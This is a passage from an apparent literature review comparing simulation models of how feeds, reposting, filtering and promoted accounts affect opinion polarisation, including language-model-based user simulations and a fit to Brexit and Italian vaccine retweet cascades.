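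Polarisation can fall in this way without two peaks merging. If users receive only the item at 0, the published formulas imply that their opinions settle at 18% of their starting values, so someone who starts at 0.8 ends at about 0.15 and someone who starts at −0.8 ends at about −0.15. Dispersion falls by 82%, but the distribution keeps its shape, so BC doesn't change. Davidson and Ye would therefore record a large drop in polarisation, while Oliveira and colleagues would record none.

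The number of available stances also affected the outcome, at moderate selectivity and with a virality weight of 0.5:

| Stances | Typical result |
|---|---|
| 2 (only −1 and 1) | Both measures rise steeply, and users like and watch over 90% of what they receive |
| 3, 5, 7 or 9 | The item at 0 goes viral, and both measures fall substantially |
| 4, 6 or 8 | An item away from 0 can go viral, and the falls are smaller |
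| 11 or more | Usually nothing goes viral, and opinions change little |

With two stances, the feed contains only extreme items. A user who starts at 0.2 and keeps receiving the item at 1 ends at about 0.92. Adding a third stance at 0 reverses the result because most users are closer to 0 than to either end, so the new item gets the most likes. With 11 stances, users can find something close to their own opinion, and likes are more spread out. In one such run, the item at 0 still got the most likes, but only 21% of the total.

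More variety therefore doesn't steadily reduce polarisation in this model. A moderate option helps when there are few enough alternatives for it to dominate. This variety differs from the kind µ controls, because new items in Oliveira and colleagues' model always come from the whole scale.

The benefit of virality also depends on the absence of repulsion. Under the rules of Oliveira and colleagues, a viral item at 0.1 could still unite most users, but one at 0.8 could divide them. Davidson and Ye defend their result by noting that viral content is often inoffensive material such as jokes and memes. But a joke with no political content differs from a moderate political post, and there is no obvious reason it would bring two political camps together.

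Davidson and Ye's feed also counts likes from the whole population, so only one item can go viral at a time unless there are just two stances. On a real platform, each camp can have its own viral posts. They acknowledge this limitation and suggest grouping users who behave alike, which would let different items go viral in different groups.

A popularity reward may also be easy to manipulate. When the feed uses only the previous step's likes, it keeps favouring whichever item is ahead after the first step. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca note in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) that rewarding early engagement gives people a reason to use click farms and bots. In Davidson and Ye's model, a burst of fake likes at the start could determine where everyone's opinions gather.

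### Creators who adapt to the feed

The stances in Davidson and Ye's model never change, but some people who make content for a living do adapt to feeds. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026), a study of how creators moderate comments, cites research in which some creators adjusted their work because they believed that feeds favour provocative content.

Such responses could undermine the common remedy of mixing some random content into narrow feeds. De Pasquale and colleagues show how this remedy works when the supply of content is fixed. In their example, converted to the scale from −1 to 1, the feed shows users above 0 an item at 1 and everyone else an item at −1. Opinions move by averaging, so without random content every user drifts to one end of the scale.

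Now suppose that a share ε of recommendations comes at random from the whole scale. For users who stay on the positive side, the average item received is at 1 − ε, and their opinions settle around that value. With ε = 0.2, there are still two camps, but they end up near 0.8 and −0.8 instead of 1 and −1. In simulations of 100 users over 30 steps, more random content reduced polarisation. It also reduced engagement, which the model assumes depends on agreement.

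In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) reach a much less favourable conclusion about random content by letting creators change as well. They represent each user and creator as a direction in space. The match between a user and a creator is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 at 0°, 0 at 90° and −1 at 180°. At each step, the feed recommends one creator to each user, with a probability proportional to e^(β × match). A larger β makes recommendations more personalised, and β = 0 makes them completely random.

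If u is the user's direction and v the creator's, the updates are

new u = u + η_u × f × v

new v = v + η_c × (average of g × u over the creator's audience)

with both results rescaled to length 1. The rates η_u and η_c control the speed of change. The reactions f and g are positive when the match is positive and negative when it is negative. Users therefore move towards content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators move towards viewers who like their work and away from those who don't.

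For example, suppose a creator's only viewer is 60° away. With both rates at 0.1, f equal to the match and g equal to its sign, the angle shrinks to about 53° in one step. A starting angle of 120° would grow to about 127°. Attraction changes to repulsion at 90°, halfway to complete opposition, as it does at a gap of 1 in Oliveira and colleagues' model.

Lin and colleagues prove that almost every starting arrangement ends with all users and creators in one tight group or two opposite ones, provided each creator's chance of reaching each user always stays at or above a fixed positive minimum. The proof also requires that g is the sign of the match, η_u is below 1/2, and η_c is at most half of η_u times the smallest strength of a user's reaction.

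The proof shows that from almost any arrangement, some finite sequence of recommendations leads to such an outcome, and that the system can't leave it afterwards. If every recommendation remains possible, such a sequence eventually occurs. This guarantees a loss of variety but not polarisation, because the result could be either consensus or two camps. The proof also gives no useful estimate of how long this takes.

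Lin and colleagues simulated 100 users and 50 creators for 1,000 steps in a ten-dimensional space, repeating each setting 100 times. Nearly all the runs moved towards polarisation, even though they did not meet all the conditions of the theorem. The next table shows the results for β = 1 when the feed could choose only from each user's closest matches. The polarisation score is the average absolute value of the match between creators.

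| Creators the feed can choose from | Polarisation score | Variety of recommendations to one user |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.00 |

A score of 1.00 could mean either consensus or two opposite groups. The runs in the first row ended in polarisation, because the average match between users and their recommendations was 0.76, exactly the value that two equal and opposite groups would give. Consensus would give 1. The variety in that row comes from occasionally showing users the opposite camp, which they dislike.

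At the other extreme, randomly placed creators would score about 0.27. Matching each user to a single creator preserved the original variety across the platform, although each user saw almost none of it. Lin and colleagues explain that broad recommendations give all creators similar audiences, so the creators move in similar directions, while narrow recommendations give them different audiences to follow.

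Random content reduces variety in this model because it gives every creator a chance of reaching every user, which is the theorem's main condition. In a simulation based on film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, less personalised recommendations and a feed that deliberately varied what each user saw also led to faster polarisation. But personalisation that removed only the creators a user would dislike still caused severe polarisation, while a stricter limit of about 45° reduced it.

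The different results for random content can't be attributed to creators alone, because the models also differ in how users respond to what they see. Users in De Pasquale and colleagues' model move towards everything they see, whereas users in Lin and colleagues' model move away from content they dislike. A fair test would add adapting creators and repulsion separately, to show the effect of each.

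*Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization* (Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a test by combining creators who adapt with averaging. Users also influence one another through a social network and stay partly attached to their starting opinions. In simulations of 600 users and 50 creators, a feed that recommended the closest creators produced distinct clusters. When the feed instead aimed for the average opinion of everyone within three links of the user, the clusters became much less distinct and user satisfaction remained high. Extending this to six links reduced clustering further but made users much less satisfied.

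Broader recommendations can therefore help even when creators adapt, if people move towards what they see. Schüepp and colleagues also broadened recommendations in a different way, by choosing content near the views of a user's wider circle instead of at random.

None of these models includes creators who benefit from being disliked. In Lin and colleagues' model, creators move away from hostile viewers and gain no extra reach from hostility. If angry reactions increased a post's reach, creators might move towards whatever provoked those reactions. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes engage with content they find offensive, but leave this out of their example.

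### Promoted accounts

X changed its verification system from one for notable accounts to a paid subscription that includes better placement in replies and searches. This prompted Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues to study accounts with guaranteed reach in their 2024 simulations. They compared five types of user:

| Type | Posting | Who receives the posts | Can change opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Conflicting | Followers the filter allows | Yes |
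| Priority user | Conflicting | All followers | Yes |
| Priority advocate | Aligned | All followers | Yes |
| Stubborn user | Aligned | Followers the filter allows | No |
| Ideologue | Aligned | All followers | No |

In a network of 10,000 users where conflicting posting and φ = π/4 produce echo chambers, turning randomly chosen users into priority users weakened the echo chambers. Priority advocates weakened them more, but almost 20% of all users still needed priority before the echo chambers disappeared. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues consider this share too high for a real social network.

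Promotion probably reduces polarisation because it delivers posts that the ordinary filter at φ = π/4 blocks. These are the posts that would draw followers' opinions towards them most strongly, whereas the filter already lets through the posts that repel followers most. If a filter blocked the repelling posts instead, promotion could increase polarisation.

Stubborn extremists, whose opinions are fixed at −1 or 1, can have an effect in far smaller numbers. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues added them to a network with φ set to 1.473, which normally leads to consensus, and ran 500 simulations for each share of extremists. Echo chambers had about a 50% chance of forming when 2.4% of users were stubborn extremists. When these extremists also had priority, making them ideologues, 1.9% was enough.

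Promotion therefore lowered the threshold by about a fifth, but the extremists could split the population without it. The effect was probably modest because of the choice of φ. If the consensus lies near 0, most users are about 1 away from the extremists, and the filter already delivers 99% of posts between users that far apart. Promotion matters more after followers have started to move towards the extremists, because at a gap of 0.5 it raises the delivery probability from 40% to 100%. Promotion would have a much larger effect if the filter kept extremists' posts from moderates.

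Promotion made a larger difference for stubborn centrists, whose opinions are fixed at 0. When the simulations again started from the settings that produce echo chambers, centrist ideologues, whose posts get priority, quickly brought the population's opinions to a single peak. Stubborn centrists without priority mostly failed to do this. When they made up slightly more than 0.8% of users, the other users' opinions tended to have two peaks, which became clearer as the share of stubborn centrists grew.

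The filter probably explains how moderates could sustain polarisation. At φ = π/4, followers at −0.5 and 0.5 never receive a centrist's posts. Users who start further out can move inwards until they approach these positions, where the posts stop arriving. BC would then record two peaks even though both camps had become more moderate. With priority, the posts still reach these followers, so the centrists can pull them the rest of the way to the centre.

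Centrists also accumulate followers, because nobody is ever far enough from them in opinion to unfollow them. When 20% of users were stubborn centrists, links between ordinary users almost disappeared, whereas 64% of links would have been between ordinary users if links were random. Both camps mostly followed the same centrists, so the two peaks in this experiment weren't echo chambers.

### Whose posts gain reach

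Guaranteeing delivery of some users' posts can thus unite a population or divide it, depending on who those users are. Priority users who can change their minds are drawn towards other people's posts, so they don't hold the population at any particular opinion. Ideologues do, because their own opinions are fixed, and the result depends on what those opinions are. A popularity reward promotes whoever the audience likes, so it favours moderates only if moderate posts exist and enough people like them.

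In Lin and colleagues' model, creators become less varied because they follow their audiences, so authors whose opinions can change are not always a safeguard. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' model avoids this problem by drawing new items from the whole opinion scale, whatever the author's opinion. Its priority users can therefore converge without narrowing the range of new content.

Extra reach also gives people more posts, which can change opinions faster regardless of whose posts they are. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) tests this with users simulated by language models. Over 200 steps, recommendations raised the average polarisation score of 0.64 by 0.05 to 0.12, but they also exposed users to more content. The differences were smaller when the runs with recommendations stopped after the same number of exposures as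 the version without them, typically after 113 steps.

The priority experiments also change how many posts users receive. At φ = π/4 with evenly spread opinions, an ordinary post reaches about 34% of its author's followers, so priority roughly triples its audience. If 20% of users have priority, total deliveries rise by nearly 40%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran their simulations until they were almost stable, so a difference in speed alone is less likely to explain their results.

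A larger uncertainty is who would get priority in practice. The simulated priority users are a random sample of the population, whereas paying subscribers choose to sign up. If people with fixed, extreme views are more willing to pay for reach, the results for ideologues are more relevant to a subscription scheme than those for ordinary priority users. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues had no data on priority accounts to check this.

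## Whether other simulations agree

Oliveira and colleagues found that scarce new content can split a population, but they used a single model, in which posts can repel users and new items come from the whole opinion scale. Several simulations with different assumptions about influence, feeds and content also show that reposting or filtering can divide a population, though under some rules it has the opposite effect.

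### Reposting without repulsion

The closest independent test is *Segregation Before Polarization*. It uses bounded confidence, so its 500 users can move towards a post but never away from one. At each step, every user receives posts from the accounts they follow, about 15 on average, plus 10 recommended posts. They ignore any post that is 0.45 or more from their own opinion and respond to the average of the rest:

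new opinion = old opinion + s × (average opinion of accepted posts − old opinion)

The number s is the strength of influence. Suppose s = 0.1 and a user at 0.2 receives posts at 0.4, 0.5 and −0.4. They ignore the post at −0.4, which is 0.6 away. The other two have an average opinion of 0.45, so the user moves a tenth of the way there, to 0.225.

Each user also publishes one post per step. With a fixed repost probability, this is a post they have just accepted. Otherwise it is a new post stating their current opinion. Users can unfollow an account whose post they rejected and follow whoever wrote a recommended post they accepted. This rewiring sorts users by opinion much more directly than in Oliveira and colleagues' model, where the replacement is a random account.

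The main simulations compare two kinds of recommendation. Link-based recommendation favours accounts that share many contacts with the user, while opinion-based recommendation picks the recent posts closest to the user's opinion. Some additional runs use random recommendation as a baseline.

The effect of reposting depended on whether opinions or the network divided first. When users changed their opinions quickly, two camps usually formed before much rewiring. When they changed their opinions slowly, they sorted themselves into like-minded neighbourhoods while opinions were still spread out. Runs in which the network divided first almost always ended in consensus without reposting, but a substantial share ended with two or more peaks of opinion when reposting was included. Reposting made little difference when opinions divided first.

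A network that has started to divide can still reach consensus because neighbourhoods overlap. A user at 0 who follows accounts at −0.3 and 0.3 accepts posts from both, although those two accounts would reject each other's posts. Unbroken chains of such users can slowly draw the whole population together.

*Segregation Before Polarization* treats a high repost probability as equivalent to a low µ. It presents the agreement between the two models as robust evidence that recirculating existing content is a main cause of entrenched echo chambers. The outcomes are similar, but the models differ in what counts as new content.

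A new post in this model always carries its author's opinion. If half the users are at −0.8 and half at 0.8, no new post will be moderate. In the same situation, a quarter of the new items in Oliveira and colleagues' model would still fall between −0.25 and 0.25, although users might decide not to post them. A low repost probability therefore means only that users hear what the people they follow currently think, not that they receive plenty of outside content.

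Reposting can widen the range of opinions that users receive. For example, a user at −0.3 who follows an account at 0 accepts an original post from it, because the post is only 0.3 away. If the account reposts an item at 0.4, the item is 0.7 away, so the user rejects it and may unfollow the account. Two users who largely agree can lose contact this way. In runs where the network divided first, reposting increased the number of rewiring events by 34%.

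The paper describes reposts as "high-variance information noise". Oliveira and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, in which reposting divides users by reducing the variety of content. Reposting can polarise a population in both models, but through different mechanisms.

The tested ranges barely overlap either. The repost probability in *Segregation Before Polarization* goes up to 0.5, which would correspond to µ = 0.5. Oliveira and colleagues' evenly spread population split at µ = 0.1, where new content is much scarcer.

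The acceptance threshold of 0.45 was also chosen deliberately: populations in preliminary runs tended to split in two at thresholds of around 0.4, and the slightly higher value ensured that some runs would reach consensus. A population this close to the boundary between splitting and consensus is probably easier to push from one to the other, so reposting may have a weaker effect at much lower or higher thresholds.

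Reposting can also unite a population in this model. In one example with random recommendations, two camps formed and stayed apart when nobody reposted. With a repost probability of 0.1 and the same other settings, reposts carried opinions between the camps, which gradually moved closer and then merged. The population took about nine times as long to settle as it did without reposts. These are single runs at settings where chance can decide the outcome, but they show that reposting doesn't always entrench a division.

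Opinion-based recommendation had mixed effects. Many populations that reached consensus had been polarised along the way. When rewiring was at least as strong as influence, this temporary polarisation was smaller with opinion-based than with link-based recommendation, but the comparison excludes runs that stayed divided. When rewiring and influence were about equally strong, opinion-based recommendation also made the network more likely to divide before opinions did. Reposting was most harmful under these same conditions. The paper suggests using opinion-based recommendation early in a discussion while making reposts less visible.

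### Copying one person or following the majority

The effect of a filter can depend on how many people it takes to change someone's mind. Peralta, Neri and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence, consensus*, simulate users who hold one of two opinions and sometimes switch. The probability of switching is

Q + (1 − 2Q) × dᵏ

where d is the share of a user's visible contacts who disagree with them and Q is a small chance of switching at random. When k = 1, the rule amounts to copying a randomly chosen contact, which is called pairwise influence. When k is larger, several contacts have to agree before they have much effect. A related majority rule makes users adopt the opinion that most of their contacts hold, apart from occasional random choices.

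The feed hides each disagreeing contact with probability b. For a user with many contacts, this reduces the visible share who disagree from d to

(1 − b)d / (1 − bd)

Suppose 60% of a user's contacts disagree with them and the feed hides half of those. Disagreeing contacts then make up 43% of those the user sees. Leaving random switching aside, a user who copies one contact now has a 43% chance of switching instead of 60%. A user who follows the majority would have switched without the filter, but now sees a majority on their own side and doesn't switch.

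This difference changes what happens in a network with two communities. Peralta and colleagues examined users with a tenth as many contacts in the other community as in their own. Under pairwise influence, the communities could sustain opposite opinions only with a strong enough filter. Their equations imply that, with no random switching, the feed has to hide about 51% of disagreeing contacts.

Under the majority rule, the communities could hold opposite opinions without any filter, and a strong filter could prevent this. Hiding opponents makes it harder for a new majority to form around a user, so users copy others less often and random switching has more influence. Both communities then contain a mix of the two opinions, a state called coexistence. In the model with adjustable k, the change between these patterns is gradual and occurs around k = 2.

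In coexistence, about half the population holds each opinion. Because there are only two opinions, the bimodality coefficient is 1, as it is in polarisation. The two states differ in whether opinions match the communities. A strong filter under the majority rule can therefore prevent echo chambers without reducing the division of opinion in the population as a whole.

Peralta and colleagues also ran the pairwise rule on a real network of 973 American political blogs from around the 2004 election, with the feed hiding 80% of disagreeing contacts. From some starting positions, about 9% of the liberal blogs and 92% of the conservative ones ended up holding the same one of the two opinions, or the reverse. The result therefore doesn't require an artificially tidy network. But because the opinions were simulated, the test doesn't show that filtering divided the actual blogs.

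Users in Oliveira and colleagues' model react to each post separately, so their behaviour is closer to pairwise influence than to majority rule. If people change their minds only after seeing the same view from several others, the filter and the supply of new content could both affect polarisation differently than they do in this model.

*Opinion formation on social networks with algorithmic bias* (Peralta, Kertész and Iñiguez, 2021) extended the model to a platform that hides one opinion more often than the other. A strong enough imbalance could determine which opinion prevailed.

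*Modelling Opinion Dynamics in the Age of Algorithmic Personalisation* (Perra and Rocha, 2018) uses a rule similar to pairwise influence. Each of its 100,000 simulated users sees up to 20 posts and adopts an opinion with a probability equal to that opinion's share of the posts. The feeds differ only in how they order posts, as described earlier, and each discards any posts after the first 20.

In networks where a user's friends tend to be friends with each other, clusters of like-minded users formed even when the overall balance of opinion stayed the same. They also formed when the feed ignored opinions. When feeds had room for only five posts, the random and newest-first feeds produced stronger clusters than the feed that favoured agreement. Perra and Rocha suggest that favouring agreement can over-represent a local minority, because it shows minority users the few posts that support them.

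The feed that favoured agreement had a clearer effect when one opinion started with only 20% of users. The minority's share fell to between 6% and 9%, depending on the network, whereas it held steady under the other orderings. Favouring agreement protects the larger side more because the smaller side may have too few posts to fill a user's feed. Suppose a feed shows 20 of 30 available posts, and 24 of the 30 support the majority opinion while 6 support the minority. A majority user sees only majority posts and has no chance of switching. A minority user sees all 6 minority posts but also 14 majority posts, and so has a 70% chance of switching.

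### Filtering when people keep a private opinion

Feeds can also polarise a population in which people only ever move towards each other. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, give every user a fixed innate opinion, which reflects their background, and an expressed opinion, which can change. The rule for updating the expressed opinion is

(innate opinion + sum of others' expressed opinions × weights) / (1 + sum of weights)

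Each weight represents how much the user interacts with another person. For example, a user with an innate opinion of 0.8 and one contact, weighted 1, whose opinion is −0.4 expresses an opinion of 0.2. If the feed reduces the weight to 0.5, the user's expressed opinion moves back to 0.4.

Chitra and Musco then add a network administrator who adjusts the weights to reduce disagreement. They measure disagreement by multiplying the squared difference between two users' opinions by the weight between them, then adding up the results for all pairs. The administrator can change the network only within a set limit and must keep each user's total interaction the same. These adjustments make users hear more from people who agree with them and less from those who don't, and their opinions move back towards their innate ones.

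The model was applied to networks of 556 Reddit users and 548 Twitter users, with opinions estimated from their posts. When the overall change in weights was limited to half the size of the original weights (a limit of 0.5), polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, increased about 700-fold on Reddit and 60-fold on Twitter. On Reddit, disagreement also rose at limits below 0.7, even though the administrator's changes were meant to reduce it.

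These multiples make the change seem larger than it was. On a scale from −1 to 1, the variance can't exceed 1, so it can increase 700-fold only if it starts below 1/700, which means a standard deviation of less than 0.04. The Reddit users in the model therefore agreed almost completely before the administrator intervened, and even a moderate spread of opinion would have been a very large relative increase.

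A simplified network shows why such agreement can be fragile. Suppose one community has an innate opinion of 1 and the other −1. If users have an average of c contacts in the other community, the expressed opinions settle at 1/(2c + 1) and −1/(2c + 1).

| Contacts in the other community | Expressed opinions | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 and −0.09 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.33 and −0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 |

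The number of contacts within a user's own community makes no difference. A few links between communities are enough to keep expressed opinions close together, and removing them restores the original division. The bimodality coefficient, which Oliveira and colleagues use, would be 1 in every row, so it would not reflect any of this change.

The effect also depends on the administrator's objective. Chitra and Musco found that a small change to it greatly reduced the rise in polarisation while increasing disagreement by at most 5%.

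The division in this result persists because innate opinions never change. Without innate opinions, everyone in a connected network would eventually agree, and a filter that left some links in place could only delay agreement. The result does not depend on reposting, a shortage of new content or repulsion.

### Users played by language models

Some recent simulations replace the formula for opinion change with a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The program describes a user to the language model, shows it a post and asks how that user would respond. The response can depend on the post's wording as well as the opinion it expresses. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, readers who disagreed with a post about remote work moved towards its author by an average of 0.23, but by only 0.06 when a dismissive sentence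 was added. The numerical models above could not reproduce this difference, because both versions of the post express the same opinion.

The main experiment compares recommended links with recommended posts in a network of 100 users with about five contacts each. Recommended links add 200 permanent connections before the simulation starts, while recommended posts show each new post to four extra users. The researchers chose these numbers to give both systems a similar reach. Each reader's new opinion depends only on their current opinion, their stubbornness, the post and whether they know its author.

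Both systems raised polarisation, measured as variance, but they also gave users more to read. A post reached about five people without recommendations and about nine with them.

When the researchers compared runs with equal numbers of exposures, variance was 0.64 without recommendations and between 0.68 and 0.72 with them. The increase was therefore between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with between 0.05 and 0.12 when exposures were not equalised. More reading explains part of the effect, but apparently not all of it. The remaining differences are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs, with standard deviations of around 0.15.

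In some cases, very large numbers of recommendations led to less polarisation than moderate numbers, possibly because they exposed users to people who disagreed with them.

The volume of posts complicates comparisons in numerical models too. In Oliveira and colleagues' model, φ affects both how many posts arrive and which ones, and at φ = π/2 the two extreme camps receive none. At other settings, comparing runs after equal numbers of deliveries would help separate the effect of the number of posts from the effect of their selection. Chitra and Musco largely avoid this problem by fixing each user's total interaction, and *Segregation Before Polarization* does so by recommending the same number of posts under each system.

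*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) also kept the size of the feed constant. It used a language model to simulate 500 users based on respondents to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. Users could comment on news headlines, repost and follow others. Each feed contained five posts from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts. The simulation measured who followed whom but didn't measure changes in opinion.

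The users mostly followed members of their own party, and only about 8% of links crossed party lines. A tenth of users had 75–80% of all followers. Users with stronger partisan views had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11).

Larooij and Törnberg then tested six changes to the platform, in more extreme forms than a real company would be likely to adopt:

| Change | Main effect |
|---|---|
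| Show posts from other accounts newest first | Attention spread more evenly, but partisan users gained more influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | Attention spread somewhat more evenly |
| Favour posts from the other party | Little effect |
| Favour posts that show empathy and reasoning | Links across party lines rose to about 13%, but attention became more concentrated |
| Hide follower and repost counts | Slightly more following and reposting |
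| Hide user biographies | Little effect |

They conclude that the problems may lie in the basic structure of social media, because reposts determine which accounts people discover and follow. They say the problems arise without recommendation algorithms, but the basic version of their platform recommends popular posts. The newest-first version supports this claim better, because it removed the popularity ranking and the parties remained just as separate.

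Later work suggests that much of this separation came from the user descriptions. Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, ran a similar simulation on the same platform and removed some political statements from those descriptions. In the original version, a survey respondent who rated a party 90 or more out of 100 became a user who "loves" that party, and one who rated it 10 or less became a user who hates it. The descriptions also gave the user's party and 2020 vote.

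With all these statements included, the parties were almost completely separate. Removing them raised the number of links between parties close to the levels in real Twitter networks, even though users still had an ideology and a list of political concerns. In one study that Michailidis and colleagues cite, 21.5% of links between American legislators on Twitter crossed party lines. Removing the statements only from users' public biographies had little effect, so the separation came mainly from the private instructions that guided each user's behaviour.

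A possible explanation is that surveys ask people for opinions on subjects they rarely think about. Someone may dislike a party intensely when asked but spend most of their time online reading about football. A language model given a description that includes "you hate" that party may treat the statement as relevant to every decision. Adding non-political interests to the descriptions didn't solve the problem.

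This weakens the argument that the platform's structure caused the separation, because the same platform produced very different networks when the descriptions changed. The result doesn't show which description is right. No version matched all the real-world benchmarks, and Michailidis and colleagues warn that matching one isn't enough to validate a simulation.

Language models also have biases that can directly affect the results. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, simulated users who read a post from the opposite side moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. Averaged over all combinations of reader and author, one model shifted opinions by +0.022 per post and another by −0.029. A user who reads ten posts could therefore drift by 0.2 or 0.3 because of the language model alone.

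Other simulations of this kind differ on whether polarisation appears at all. *Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites one in which users drifted towards consensus unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias, and another in which polarisation emerged in networks of thousands of users. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes software that reproduced an earlier echo chamber simulation, in which showing users the views of like-minded neighbours can increase polarisation. Reproducing a simulation makes it less likely that a coding error or a lucky run explains the result, but both versions can still model users unrealistically in the same way.

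Researchers can use these simulations more modestly, to decide what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several possible changes to a platform in simulation before trying them with human participants. A misleading simulation could still lead researchers to discard a good idea, but they wouldn't have to rely on it to show that a change works.

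### The models compared

Only Oliveira and colleagues vary the rate at which content enters from outside the population and track how opinions respond. The other simulations therefore don't directly test their result for µ, but they support the broader conclusion that a feed's effect depends on how users react to posts and where those posts come from.

| Model | Influence rule | Feed rule | Source of new content | Outcome |
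|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues | Attraction to near items, repulsion from distant ones, on average | Filters by the gap between author and follower | Random items from the whole scale, at rate µ | Scarce new content can split a population; plentiful new content can undo a split under aligned posting |
| *Segregation Before Polarization* | Averaging of posts less than 0.45 away | Adds random, link-based or opinion-based recommendations | Authors' current opinions | Reposting can turn consensus into polarisation when the network divides first |
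| Peralta and colleagues, pairwise influence | Copying one contact | Hides some contacts who disagree | Contacts' current opinions | A strong filter allows two communities to hold opposite opinions |
| Peralta and colleagues, group influence | Following the majority | Hides some contacts who disagree | Contacts' current opinions | A strong filter favours a mixture of opinions in both communities |
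| Perra and Rocha | Adopting an opinion in proportion to its share of the feed | Orders posts randomly, by age or by agreement | Authors' current opinions | Like-minded clusters form in tightly knit networks; favouring agreement shrinks a minority |
| Chitra and Musco | Averaging, with a fixed innate opinion | Shifts interaction towards people who agree | Contacts' current opinions | Variance rises sharply from near-consensus |
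| Davidson and Ye | Attraction to every item watched | Combines personal preferences with recent likes | A fixed set of stances | Rewarding popularity can reduce polarisation |
| *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* | A language model chooses the new opinion | Adds links or extra readers | Posts written from authors' current opinions | Polarisation rises, partly because users read more |
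| Larooij and Törnberg | None measured; users choose whom to follow | Mixes followed accounts with popular posts | Comments on news headlines | Parties separate, and six changes to the platform have limited effects |
| Michailidis and colleagues | None measured during the simulation; users choose whom to follow | Newest first, or favours the other party | Comments on news headlines | Separation falls when user descriptions contain fewer partisan statements |

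## How the model compares with data on cascades and on people's reactions

Agreement between simulations can't establish that real people follow the simulated rules. Oliveira and colleagues fitted their model to records of retweets, which gives some idea of whether content spreads realistically in the model. The fit doesn't test whether opinions change realistically, which depends mostly on the assumption that posts far from a reader's opinion tend to push the reader further away.

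### The fit to retweets

Oliveira and colleagues used two existing Twitter datasets. One covers the Brexit referendum, from May to July 2016, and the other covers arguments about vaccines in Italy in 2018.

| | Brexit | Italian vaccine debate |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 7,589 | 14,315 |
| Follower links | 532,460 | 1,714,180 |
| Cascades | 19,963 | 43,923 |
| Smallest and largest cascade | 2 and 256 users | 2 and 1,468 users |

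Each simulation started with the real follower network and opinions drawn at random from the whole scale, and its users followed the conflicting posting rule. A search program looked for the settings that made the simulated cascades closest in size to the real ones.

The program measured similarity with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance. Suppose 60% of real cascades involve three users or fewer, but only 57% of simulated cascades do. The gap at that size is 0.03. The KS distance is the largest gap at any size, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

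Oliveira and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and combines the best settings found so far, to search for values of the innovation probability µ, the recommendation control φ, the step Δ by which opinions move, and the number of rounds. They repeated the search for different lengths of memory list, and the best fits had lists of 27 items for Brexit and 29 for vaccines.

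| | Permitted range | Brexit | Vaccines |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.658 | 0.093 |
| φ | 0 to π | 1.366 | 2.863 |
| Δ | 0 to 1 | 0.373 | 0.724 |
| Rounds | 150,000 to 650,000 | 637,900 | 647,400 |
| Average KS distance | | 0.0036 | 0.0139 |
| Average BC of final opinions | | 0.892 | 0.623 |

Both distances are far below 0.05, which Oliveira and colleagues call a common standard for a good fit. With the right settings, the model can reproduce the sizes of most cascades.

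The model does worse on the largest cascades, as Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge. These errors hardly affect the KS distance because there are so few large cascades. A distance of 0.0036 corresponds to 72 of the 19,963 Brexit cascades, so a simulation could get the 72 largest completely wrong and still achieve that distance. For the vaccine data, the equivalent number is about 600.

The fitted model is least accurate for the items that circulate most widely. This matters because scarce content can split the simulated population when a few items spread very widely. In the largest vaccine cascade, about 10% of all users in the network posted the same item. Users had an average of 120 followers, so the item may have reached almost everyone.

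The model's good fit for smaller cascades is also weak evidence about opinions, because the models of Weng and colleagues and of Gleeson and colleagues produce many obscure items and a few popular ones without including opinions at all.

Retweet counts can't test the conflicting posting rule either, because they don't distinguish endorsements from attacks. Keuchenius, Törnberg and Uitermark criticise echo chamber research in general for failing to separate positive from negative interactions in *Echo Chambers Are Defined by Conflict, Not Isolation*. *Online Intergroup Polarization Across Political Fault Lines*, a review, provides some indirect support for the rule by citing research in which content that made people angry was far more likely to spread. But people can also share an ally's angry post because they agree with it.

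### Problems with the fitted settings

The fitted µ for Brexit seems too high. In their preprint, Oliveira and colleagues divide the number of cascades by the sum of their sizes and treat the result as an upper bound on µ. For vaccines the bound is 0.144, and the fitted value of 0.093 is below it. For Brexit the bound is 0.272, less than half the fitted value of 0.658.

They suggest that the way the Brexit data were collected may partly explain the disagreement. The original researchers gathered retweets in a second round of collection, then removed users with four or fewer tweets and posts without any of the 100 most popular hashtags, so some cascades may be incomplete. However, the fitted value and the bound both come from these cascades. Missing retweets would affect both, so they don't obviously explain why the two disagree.

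A more likely explanation is that the data include only cascades of at least two users, so they leave out posts that nobody retweeted, and the simulation produces many of these. When µ = 0.658, the published rules imply that an item is posted at most about twice on average, whereas the average Brexit cascade involves 3.7 users. The simulated sizes could match the data so closely only if the comparison left out items that only one user posted.

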